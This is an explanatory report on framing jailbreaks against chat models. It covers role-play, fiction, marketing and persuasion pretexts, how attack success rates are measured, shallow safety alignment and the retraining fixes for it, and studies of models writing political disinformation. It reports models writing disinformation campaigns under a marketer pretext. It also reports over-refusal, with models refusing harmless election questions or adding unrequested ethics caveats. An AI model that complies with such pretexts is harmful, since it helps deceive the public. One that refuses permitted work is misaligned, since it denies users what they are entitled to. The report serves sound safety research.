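# Framing attacks on generative AI: how pretexts draw out harmful or defamatory content, and what is done about it

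## What a framing attack is and how its success is measured

Generative AI systems produce text, images and other content in response to written requests, called prompts. Developers train these systems to refuse some requests, such as those for weapon-making instructions, propaganda, or sexual pictures of real people. A framing attack is an attempt to get such content by changing the stated reason for wanting it. The user asks for much the same thing but says it is for a novel, a university course, an advertising campaign, or a game in which the model plays a part. This requires no programming or access to the system's internals, and people have been doing it since the first weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

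Framing attacks are one kind of jailbreak, which is any input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained or configured it to refuse. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "jailbreak" to 2007, when hobbyists began to remove Apple's restrictions from the first iPhone. Unlike jailbreaking a phone, jailbreaking a chat model usually changes only the conversation and leaves the model itself unaltered.

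### How a model comes to refuse

A chat system runs on a large language model, a program that its developer first trains to predict text using a very large body of writing. From this the model learns chemistry, fraud and invective, among other things. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and adds safety training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests, known as refusal, or to limit harmful answers. Much of this later training relies on ratings. People or other models compare candidate answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Safety training can also cause over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests, so a developer cannot simply increase refusals until the attacks stop.

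Operators and users also influence what a model does, alongside its developer. An operator, which may also be the developer, offers the model to the public in a product, and the user writes the request. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models names the same parties. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the operator's instructions (OpenAI calls operators "developers"), then the user's. Operators usually give their instructions in a system prompt, a standing text that precedes the conversation. It may narrow what the model will discuss, or widen it for a specialised product. A framing attack usually comes from the user, whose instructions rank lowest. The user's account of who they are and what the answer is for is just more text from the user, and the model usually cannot check it.

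Another layer consists of filters, separate classifiers that check what goes into a model or what comes out of it. Companies seldom publish how they arrange these checks, so *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers its own guess at a plausible pipeline: a rule-based check on the prompt, a step that rewrites the prompt to fit policy, a deeper safety review, the model itself, and a final check on the text or picture. According to the paper, fictional and professional pretexts get past the early steps because the request looks harmless at face value.

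OpenAI accepts that some dishonest pretexts will pass every check on content, and in those cases it can act against the account. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The model should answer, even though a thief could send the same message. OpenAI treats a thief's use of the answer as human misuse, for which the user may lose the account. Operators who break OpenAI's policies can also lose access to its API, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*.

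Using these measures together is usually called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-release monitoring to limit the damage when any one of them fails.

### The classes of framing attack

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines an attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ in place of a request P that the model would refuse. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. In a framing attack, P′ is in ordinary language and leaves P largely intact, but adds a wrapper, which is text around the request that gives it a false or misleading context or purpose.

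Other jailbreaks work without a believable story. An encoding attack hides the words of the request, for instance in a cipher or in a language that safety training barely covered. An optimised string is a run of characters, often gibberish, that a computer search has found to make the model more likely to comply. Attackers can also hide instructions in a document or web page that the model reads during another task, in which case the user may be the victim. Attackers freely combine these methods with stories, and a measured success rate often applies to the combination.

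Two taxonomies from 2025 classify the pretexts used in jailbreaks. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) groups jailbreaks into seven families by how they get past the safeguards. Mustafa and colleagues group them by what the user does, with separate lists for text and images.

| Class | What the wrapper conveys | Giarrusso and colleagues | Mustafa and colleagues |
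|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | The model is a character, often one without rules | Role play | Fictional role play and worldbuilding |
| Fiction | The content belongs to a story, a joke or an imagined world | Fictional framing | Fictional role play and worldbuilding |
| Professional or commercial purpose | The user needs the content for work | Benign context framing | Expert impersonation; also a novelist's request for research |
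| Education | The content serves teaching, study or public information | Benign context framing | Expert impersonation for text; pseudo-educational framing for images |
| Persuasion | Logic, authority, emotion or urgency speaks for answering | Persuasion | No class of its own |
| Gradual escalation | Each turn looks harmless and goes slightly further than the last | Incremental poisoning | Multi-turn or gradual escalation |

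The categories in the two lists do not fully match. Mustafa and colleagues put persuasive prompts under fictional role play, while Giarrusso and colleagues treat persuasion as a separate family. Both lists also require a judgement that cannot be made from the text alone, since a real novelist and someone posing as one may send the same words.

Giarrusso and colleagues applied their attack classes to dialogues from 48 master's students at Sapienza University in Rome, who attacked Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, in two-hour sessions. Of the 1,364 dialogues, 185 succeeded. Dialogues that used impersonation or fiction, the family that also contains benign context framing, succeeded in 105 of 696 cases (15.1%), those that used persuasion in 14.4%, and those that used encoding and obfuscation in 9.4%. Plain requests with no technique succeeded in 7 of 110 cases (6.4%).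 Impersonation or fiction and persuasion therefore each roughly doubled the students' chances, but the test covered only one small model and most dialogues carried several labels. Some tasks were to extract harmful information, while others were only to extract a secret word that the system prompt told the model to keep.

Success rates can differ much more between models than between techniques. Mustafa and colleagues gave seven chat models 15 harmful tasks under the pretext of a novelist's research. The attack never worked on Claude Sonnet 4, but it worked on 20% of tasks with Gemini, 66.7% with ChatGPT 4o, and all of them with Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. With only 15 tasks, a single answer changes a model's success rate by almost seven points, which is far too little to explain the gap between 0% and 100%. They also report that recent models mostly refuse when the user merely poses as an expert,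 so one type of framing can stop working while similar ones still succeed.

### Early jailbreaks and two explanations

The best-known early wrapper was "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a family of role-play prompts that cast the model as a character free of its usual rules. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of jailbreaks in circulation, was named after them. It collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. They came from 803 accounts, 79% of which posted a jailbreak only once, while 28 accounts kept improving theirs for more than 100 days.

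Shen and colleagues then tested the prompts on six models, with questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. The five most effective prompts succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of these had been online for over 240 days. Three outside filters helped little, cutting the success rate by 9.1, 3 and 1.9 percentage points. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts dropped below a 10% success rate. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%, which suggests that the new defence detected particular texts more than the trick behind them.

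Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why such prompts work on a model that refuses the bare request, and later work still starts from them. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these goals against each other, so that a refusal would mean breaking an instruction or writing something improbable. They put DAN in this category because it surrounds the request with dense instructions for playing the character. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can understand some inputs that it has never learnt to refuse. Their clearest example is a request in Base64, a standard code that turns data into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols.

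They built new attacks based on each principle and tested them on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 taken from the companies' own safety testing. To check the mechanism, they took a prompt whose style rules excluded the usual wording of a refusal and reversed those rules. GPT-4 then produced no restricted content on any request in the set.

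This is good evidence about prompts that dictate the form of an answer, but weaker evidence about pretexts, which only state a purpose. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) counts phrases such as "for educational purposes" as a case of competing objectives, because they appeal to the model's goal of being helpful. They could equally be a case of mismatched generalisation, since safety training may have included the bare request many times but hardly ever the same request inside a lesson plan. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. More varied training examples should fix a gap in coverage, whereas Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not resolve competing objectives, because the fault lies in what training optimises. The question is still open, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025)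 describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood.

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied everyday persuasion instead of role-play scripts. They drew on psychology, marketing and communication research to list 40 persuasion techniques under 13 strategies, including expert endorsement, emotional appeal, time pressure and misrepresentation. They then trained a language model to rewrite plain harmful requests with these techniques. Within ten trials, the rewritten requests succeeded more than 92% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and outperformed attacks that rely on optimised strings. The result suggested that jailbreaking doesn't require specialist skill. However, the success rate counts a request as successful if any of the ten trials works, so it can overstate how often a single attempt would succeed.

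### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a stated attack, number of tries and way of judging. For n requests it is

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

where sᵢ is 1 if request i counts as a success and 0 if it does not. The arithmetic is trivial, and the trouble lies in what goes into it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two such rates support a comparison only if they estimate comparable quantities and if each measures its quantity accurately. Many published comparisons fail one test or the other.

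The choice of requests affects the measured success rate, because a model's answer to a harmless request can be counted as a successful attack. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier evaluation. Between 31% and 52% of them, depending on the model, had succeeded there with no attack at all. Some asked for things like tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the companies' policies forbids. Of ten requests about political activity, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless.

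The number of tries matters even more. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

Suppose p, the probability that a single try succeeds, is 5%. Twenty independent tries all fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so the attacker succeeds at least once with a probability of about 64%. One paper could therefore report 5% and another 64% for the same attack on the same model. By the same formula, a 92% success rate within ten independent trials requires only about 22% per trial. Zeng and colleagues varied the persuasion technique between trials, so 22% is not an estimate of their single-trial rate, but the calculation shows how much ten trials can raise the reported rate.

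The 64% also holds only if every request has the same 5% chance of success. If five requests in a hundred always succeed and the other 95 never do, the success rate is 5% after one try and still 5% after twenty. The average single-try rate is therefore not enough to predict how often an attacker who keeps trying would succeed.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published case of this confusion, a comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 answers per request to choose from, and the rival had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent 160 requests with no wrapper to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 answers to each, at a setting that makes the output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in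 the earlier evaluation had reached 88% on that model with about as many tries. The judges differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a framing attack scored on its best result out of many tries should at least beat repeating the plain request.

Measuring success also requires deciding which answers count as harmful. Researchers may search the answer for phrases of refusal, run a classifier, ask people, or use a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Only five had developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. They then ran eight automated evaluators from this literature on identical answers. On 520 answers from Llama 3, a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark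 counted 1.9% as successful attacks, and OpenAI's moderation tool counted 7.7%. On Llama 2, the HarmBench classifier counted 4.4% and the moderation tool 3.5%. Llama 3 therefore looked safer than Llama 2 by the HarmBench classifier but less safe by the moderation tool. One researcher's hand labels showed hardly any difference between the models. Some of the disagreement was plain error, as when the moderation tool flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

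The success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting an attack as successful. When a judge model graded answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Zeng and colleagues counted only a 5, which makes their 92% more impressive than it would be under a looser cutoff.

Framing attacks pose a problem for judges that other jailbreaks do not, because the pretext often shapes the answer. In one case, Llama 3 was asked for fake news and wrote an absurd story about pirates. Two of the evaluators that Wan and colleagues tested flagged it for violence, and two others classified it as parody. The model did roughly what the request asked, but the story could not have deceived anyone. Researchers have to decide whether compliance is enough for an attack to count as successful or whether the answer must also be capable of doing harm, but in many papers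 they leave that decision to the software.

Even with an agreed definition, a judge's errors can distort a comparison. If a judge catches a share t of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless ones, the reported success rate will average tα + f(1 − α), where α is the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rate is 60% for the system where t = 0.90 and f = 0.30, and 46% for the one where t = 0.76 and f = 0.16, so the first wrongly appears less safe.

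Measured error rates are often much higher than in this example. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), three judge models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers, while a dedicated classifier caught 97% but also flagged too many harmless ones. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks over several turns, two judges differed by about 30% on the same models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), judges fell to near chance on attacks and models unlike those researchers had validated them on. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports results under several judges, which at least lets readers see how much a result depends on the choice of judge.

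Large differences can still show up despite these measurement problems. All eight evaluators in Wan and colleagues' comparison ranked a strong attack far above a weak one. Comparisons are safest within a single test that treats all models alike. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test, run in July 2026 for the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers tried 1,000 random and 500 expert-built combinations of known techniques on four leading models, with requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They counted a combination as a "universal" jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area. The expert-built combinations included 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts exclude any combination that works 74% of the time, and they do not isolate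 framing, because the combinations mixed story and role-play wrappers with encodings and other devices. But the judge is unlikely to account for a difference between 385 and none. How well a known jailbreak works now depends heavily on which company's model it is used against.

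## The marketing pretext: a disinformation campaign presented as social media strategy

In September 2025 Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, two data scientists at the University of Technology Sydney, described a framing attack with a commercial pretext in an article that the university republished from The Conversation. They asked a commercial language model to create disinformation about Australian political parties, and it refused. When they presented the same request as a simulation in which the model was a social media marketer giving general strategic advice, it wrote a whole campaign. The campaign falsely portrayed the Labor Party's policy on superannuation, Australia's system of retirement savings, as a kind of inheritance tax, and included posts adapted to different platforms, a hashtag plan and suggested images.

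Tian and Rizoiu write that several popular models behaved similarly. They do not name the models or say how many requests they sent, how often each version succeeded or how they judged the answers. They say the work had not yet been published in a peer-reviewed journal, and they do not appear to have reported it in a later paper. The experiment therefore shows that the pretext can work, but it does not provide an attack success rate. A fair comparison would also repeat the direct request as often as the disguised one, and they do not say whether they did this.

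The wrapper also combined fiction, role play and professional purpose, any one of which might have been enough. It called the task a simulation, gave the model a job and asked for general advice.

### Shallow safety alignment

Tian and Rizoiu take their explanation from Qi, Panda and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind, who claim in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that safety training mainly changes how a model begins its reply.

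A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the request and on whatever the reply already contains, and the system picks one. The probability of a whole reply y to a request x is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

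If the first factor is close to zero, so is the product. Safety training can therefore make a harmful reply very unlikely by making only its opening unlikely, without changing the later factors. Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the first token of a harmful answer has probability 0, but the rest would follow it with probability 1. Such a model looks perfectly safe until something forces it to begin with that token.

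To see how deep the training goes, they compared two models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, with the versions of the same models that had not yet had safety training. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. Both versions of a model then read the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and the researchers compared the probabilities that the two versions gave for token k. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of expressing how far one probability distribution lies from another:

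Dₖ = Σ pₖ(v) × log( pₖ(v) / qₖ(v) ).

Here pₖ(v) is the probability the trained version gives to token v at position k, qₖ(v) is the probability the untrained version gives it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two versions agree completely.

In an invented example, only two tokens are possible at the start, one that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer. The trained model gives them probabilities of 96% and 4%, and the untrained model gives them 10% and 90%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 2.05. If at position 20 the trained model gives two possible tokens 55% and 45%, and the untrained model gives them 50% each, the divergence is only 0.005. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in both pairs of models, with a large divergence over the first few tokens and a much smaller one afterwards. The divergence also includes changes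 from the trained versions having learnt to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

Two further tests support the claim more directly. The trained models nearly always opened their refusals with the same few words. Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests. When the researchers forced the untrained Llama 2 to begin with a similar refusal phrase, its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The untrained Gemma fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A few words of refusal thus prevented most of the harmful answers even without safety training, presumably because the models had learnt from ordinary text that people who begin a reply by declining rarely go on to comply.

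The reverse test gave the trained model, Llama 2 7B Chat, the start of a harmful answer to continue. The model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers do not write ones that start to explain a crime and then break off to refuse. Training on ratings has a similar gap, because the model is rated on its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training can rarely penalise what would follow one.

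### The proposed remedies

To supply the missing examples, Qi and colleagues made 256 "safety recovery examples", each consisting of a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The harmful beginning was empty in half of the training cases and 1 to 100 tokens long in the rest. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on these examples, mixed with harmless requests and the model's own earlier answers to them so that it would stay useful.

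| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed settings for random word choice | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Retraining made the model only slightly less useful. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, judges preferred the retrained model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before retraining.

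Their other remedy concerns fine-tuning, in which a customer trains an existing model further on data of its own. This can undo safety training quickly. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. So Qi and colleagues changed the training rule to protect those tokens. In ordinary fine-tuning every token in an example pulls on the model with the same basic weight. In theirs, the weight at position t is

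wₜ = 2σ( βₜ × (log P_old − log P_new) ),

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), P_old is the probability that the original model gave to the token and P_new the probability it has now. At the start the two are equal and the weight is 1. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely than it used to be, the weight shrinks, and a larger βₜ makes it shrink faster. They set β to 2 for positions two to five (0.5 for the very first) and to 0.1 for everything later. If a token has become ten times likelier than it was, its weight falls to about 0.02 where β is 2, but only to about 0.89 where β is 0.1. The opening is nearly frozen, then, and the rest of the reply can still adapt to the customer's data.

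With this rule, fine-tuning on the harmful examples left Llama 2 with an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under the ordinary rule. When the training data was a harmless set of conversation summaries, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate to 23.4%, while the constrained version kept it at 3.2% with almost the same quality of summary. On school mathematics, the constraint reduced the share of questions Llama 2 answered correctly from 41.7% to 37.4%.

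*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) continued this line of work. It trained three models in stages and measured how strongly the training suppressed unsafe text at each token position. Between tokens 20 and 100, staged training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training.

### Whether the theory explains the marketing case

Once the model Tian and Rizoiu tested had begun to write its campaign, it carried on through the posts, hashtags and picture ideas without stopping. Shallow alignment explains this part of their findings well, since a model whose safety training acts mostly on the opening of a response would be expected to continue once it has started.

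The depth of the safety training does much less to explain why the model began to comply at all. In the tests with supplied openings, the researchers put the harmful first tokens in place. A user with a marketing pretext can only change the request. The model still generated its own first token, at exactly the position where its safety training should have been strongest, and it complied. Something about the pretext must have changed its response, and the two explanations by Wei and colleagues are better candidates for what that was. The instruction to be a helpful marketer may have competed with the training to refuse, or the safety training may have covered bare requests for disinformation but few campaign briefs.

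Qi and colleagues did not test pretexts. Their closest attack was the optimised string, which also works only through the request. On their 330 requests, recovery training halved the string's success rate but cut that of supplied openings by more than nine tenths. On another set of requests, the training cut the string's success rate by more than two thirds, from 65.6% to 19.0%, so the contrast is only weak evidence that making the training deeper helps more against a bad start to the response than against a misleading prompt.

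A further limit of recovery training here is that it can only help if the model can tell, halfway through, that the text is harmful. Half a set of posts attacking a pension policy looks like politics, so it is harder to recognise as harmful than half a set of instructions for a weapon.

Tian and Rizoiu go further than Qi and colleagues and write that the model "isn't truly aware of what is harmful". *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that this is true in general. In its tests, a model's internal state separated harmful from harmless content more clearly as a reply got longer, when read at the markers that normally open the model's turn. The information can therefore be present without leading to a refusal, though it may not be present when the harmful text is a plausible set of political posts.

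The shallow alignment theory would be fairly easy to test directly. Researchers could place the opening of the finished campaign after the plain request for disinformation and see whether the model continues it, as the theory predicts. They could also send the marketing pretext to a model with recovery training. Without such results, the theory fits the marketing case but hasn't been shown to explain it.

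### Larger studies of political disinformation

The marketing experiment is one of several studies of whether models will write political falsehoods, most of which found that users hardly needed a pretext. For *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) built DisElect, a set of 2,200 requests. It covers four stages of a British election operation: a news article, the biography of a fake social media account, a post reacting to the news, and a reply agreeing with the post. Half of the requests concerned false voting information, such as a changed election date in a particular town, and half concerned claims about 50 Members of Parliament, which could also be defamatory. The researchers tested the requests on 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024.

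Only three models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, refused more than 10% of the requests in either half. The models that refused also tended to refuse some of the 50 harmless election questions the researchers added as a control. They refused to write in a right-wing voice far more often than in a left-wing one, and about female MPs more often than about male ones. The refusals seem to have depended more on certain words and subjects than on whether a request served a deceptive campaign.

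The same study tested whether people could tell the models' text from human writing. In three experiments with 780 participants each, people saw items by one model mixed with items by human writers and labelled each as human or AI. Text from nine of the 13 models passed as human more than half the time, and Llama 3's did so 62% of the time. These models are now old, so DisElect is useful mainly as a baseline for how readily models in 2024 wrote such material when asked directly.

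Other studies examined one part of a marketing brief, the target audience. *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024) asked models in English for false articles aimed at groups such as students, parents or rural residents. The models refused and added warnings less often as the description of the group became more detailed.

Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) repeated this on a much larger scale in *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*. They took 324 false stories from fact-checking collections and asked eight models to write articles on them in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. One set of requests named no audience, while the other told the model to adapt the text to a reader defined by country, generation and political orientation, in 150 combinations. With three answers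 per request, the study produced about 1.6 million texts. It counted an article as a jailbreak if it was fluent and carried no warning or disclaimer.

The share of such articles rose from 78.2% without an audience to 82.2% with one. Put the other way round, the models held back or added a warning in 21.8% of cases before and 17.8% after, so the audience details removed a little under a fifth of the resistance that was there. The effect varied a good deal:

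| Model or language | No audience named | Audience named |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.5% | 63.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Grok 2 | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| All models, English | 75.6% | 83.5% |
| All models, Hindi | 80.3% | 80.4% |

Leite and colleagues used Gemma 2 as the judge model because it agreed best with human labels of the five models they tried. Gemma 2 therefore graded its own answers, and it also showed the largest rise in the study. The instruction to personalise named a reader and also asked for specific cultural detail, which makes the request longer and shifts its emphasis from the false story to adapting it. The rise may come from that shift as much as from the demographic details.

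Naming an audience also changed what the models wrote. An automatic classifier found an average of 3.01 different persuasion techniques in the articles with no named audience and 4.28 in those that a model had successfully tailored. So the models complied slightly more with a request written like a marketing brief, and the text they produced looked noticeably more persuasive. The classifier cannot measure whether readers would have found it more convincing.

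All eight of those models date from 2024 or earlier. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. This benchmark draws new claims every week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, and it includes a nearly controlled test of the marketing pretext. It presents each claim to 17 models in four prompts, which range from a bare request for a social media post to one that casts the model as a news influencer or advocacy campaigner. A response counts as compliance if it repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse.

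These models complied most often with the bare request, so the elaborate persona gave no advantage over simply asking. Tian and Rizoiu observed the opposite, most likely because the two teams used different plain requests for comparison. Tian and Rizoiu's direct request was openly for disinformation, which gave the model an obvious reason to refuse. None of the four versions in *InfoOps Bench* mentions disinformation or where the claim comes from. A user who doesn't mention disinformation may have little left to disguise, and an unusual persona might even draw attention to the request.

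The choice of model mattered far more than the wording, as it had in the tests of other jailbreaks. *How Far Will They Go* (2026), which tested more than 30 models on political social media content, likewise found that the strength of jailbreaks varied sharply between model families. Quelle and colleagues also ran 50 harmless factual claims through the same procedure, such as the accession of Finland and Sweden to NATO, to see what caution costs:

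| Model | State-linked claims | Harmless claims | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 72% | 62 |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% | 51 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% | 35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 91% | 25 |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% | 5 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the hardest to use for propaganda, but it also fell short on three in ten harmless claims. This was often because it added advice about journalistic ethics, which the judge model counted as weakening the post. Ministral 14B responded to both kinds of claim in almost the same way. The tests were only in English, and Quelle and colleagues expect compliance to be higher in other languages.

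The results also show that a model can begin by complying and still limit the harm in what follows. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time, yet in 35.4% of cases it removed most or all of what made the claim harmful, and it never made a claim worse. Claude Opus 5 wrote a post in 55.8% of cases but passed the claim on at full strength in only 13.2%. Shallow alignment, which describes safety as a few words of refusal at the start of a response, suited Llama 2 but no longer covers everything that current models do.

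### Why a campaign brief is hard to screen

Marketers and propagandists both write briefs that name an audience, a message, a tone and the platforms to use, and that ask for posts, hashtags and pictures. Malware and poisons are unusual things to request, but a marketer and a propagandist want the same kind of text, so its form doesn't show which of them is asking. Tailoring a message to a group can also serve honest or dishonest purposes. *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (2026) studies its use both in writing disinformation and in writing replies that counter disinformation.

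The facts that make a campaign deceptive, such as whether its message is true, usually aren't in the request. A model can sometimes check the message against what it knows, as it could with a false election date, but often it can't, because the claim is too recent or isn't simply true or false. Quelle and colleagues give the example of Russian messaging that Ukraine cannot win the war, which is a prediction. The campaign in the Sydney experiment is also hard to judge, because critics of a tax policy regularly describe it as some other, less popular tax. Deciding when this becomes disinformation takes knowledge of the policy and some judgement about rhetoric.

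The other facts concern how the client will use the text. A hundred comments written as if by a hundred different citizens might be sample copy for a training course, or someone might post them from a hundred fake accounts. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the content in DisElect looks innocuous or isn't necessarily misleading on its own. The biography of a left-wing resident of some town becomes part of a disinformation operation only when someone attaches it to a fake account.

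A model can respond to the marketing pretext by judging the content and ignoring the stated purpose, as the models that correct or soften claims do. A better cover story then doesn't help the user. In *InfoOps Bench*, Claude Opus 5 pointed out in 80.8% of its responses that a claim was false or doubtful, while Ministral 8B did so in 3.2%. But this approach offers no protection when the claims are accurate and the deception lies in who appears to be making them.

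### What real influence operations asked for

Some covert campaigns make accurate or at least arguable claims. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned. The operators of one group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote prompts in Chinese asking for short comments and images in English, in the voices of various Americans, saying that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. For one comic strip, they used reporting by a real regional newspaper. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the material alongside links to real news stories.

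OpenAI believes the operators belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. They also used ChatGPT to produce lists of usernames, code to automate logins, and reports on how to build credible accounts and avoid detection by Facebook.

OpenAI mentions no jailbreak, and the users would hardly have needed one for most of this, because a comic strip or a comment about electricity prices is an ordinary request. The operators openly asked for the voices of invented Americans, which were meant to deceive readers on X rather than to overcome a refusal by the model. The models did resist plainly abusive requests. When the same group asked for insulting comments about Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, the models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. A user in the other group, which OpenAI calls "Tech and Tariffs", asked for a design for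 a system to monitor critics online. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but no ideas on how to collect it for surveillance.

Most of the campaigns' posts drew almost no visible reaction, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its starting point. OpenAI has a stake in the subject, since one campaign criticised the building of data centres and accounts linked to the other spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. Its reports also cover only the operations it caught. An operator who used a careful pretext and avoided uploading work reports that described the whole scheme would be less likely to appear in them.

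Reports from later in 2026 are consistent with this. In August, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted a think tank. Some of its supposed researchers said it had falsely claimed them as affiliates (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*). In October, OpenAI banned more accounts linked to Russia and Iran. The Russian operatives used ChatGPT to write updates for their superiors (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*).

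*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes the Russian campaign in more detail. The campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America that recruited local people to do studies. They apparently did not know whom they were working for, and much of what the centre published was their own research. The false purpose here was a story for human employees. The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, a task for which a pretext could well be useful because a plain request would be a request for a forgery.

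Operators who meet too many refusals can also switch to other models. OpenAI notes that China's plans for covert online operations favour Chinese models run on the operators' own computers, where no company can ban them. In *InfoOps Bench*, the three small Ministral models, whose weights anyone can download, passed on or worsened the state-linked claims about nine times in ten.

Refusal by the model is therefore a weak barrier to ordinary political posts, with or without a marketing pretext. "Data Center Bandwagon" came to light through the combination of many requests, the internal reports its operators uploaded, and the fake X accounts that posted the results. A company can detect that combination by monitoring how accounts behave over time, but the model receives only the request for a comic strip about electricity prices.

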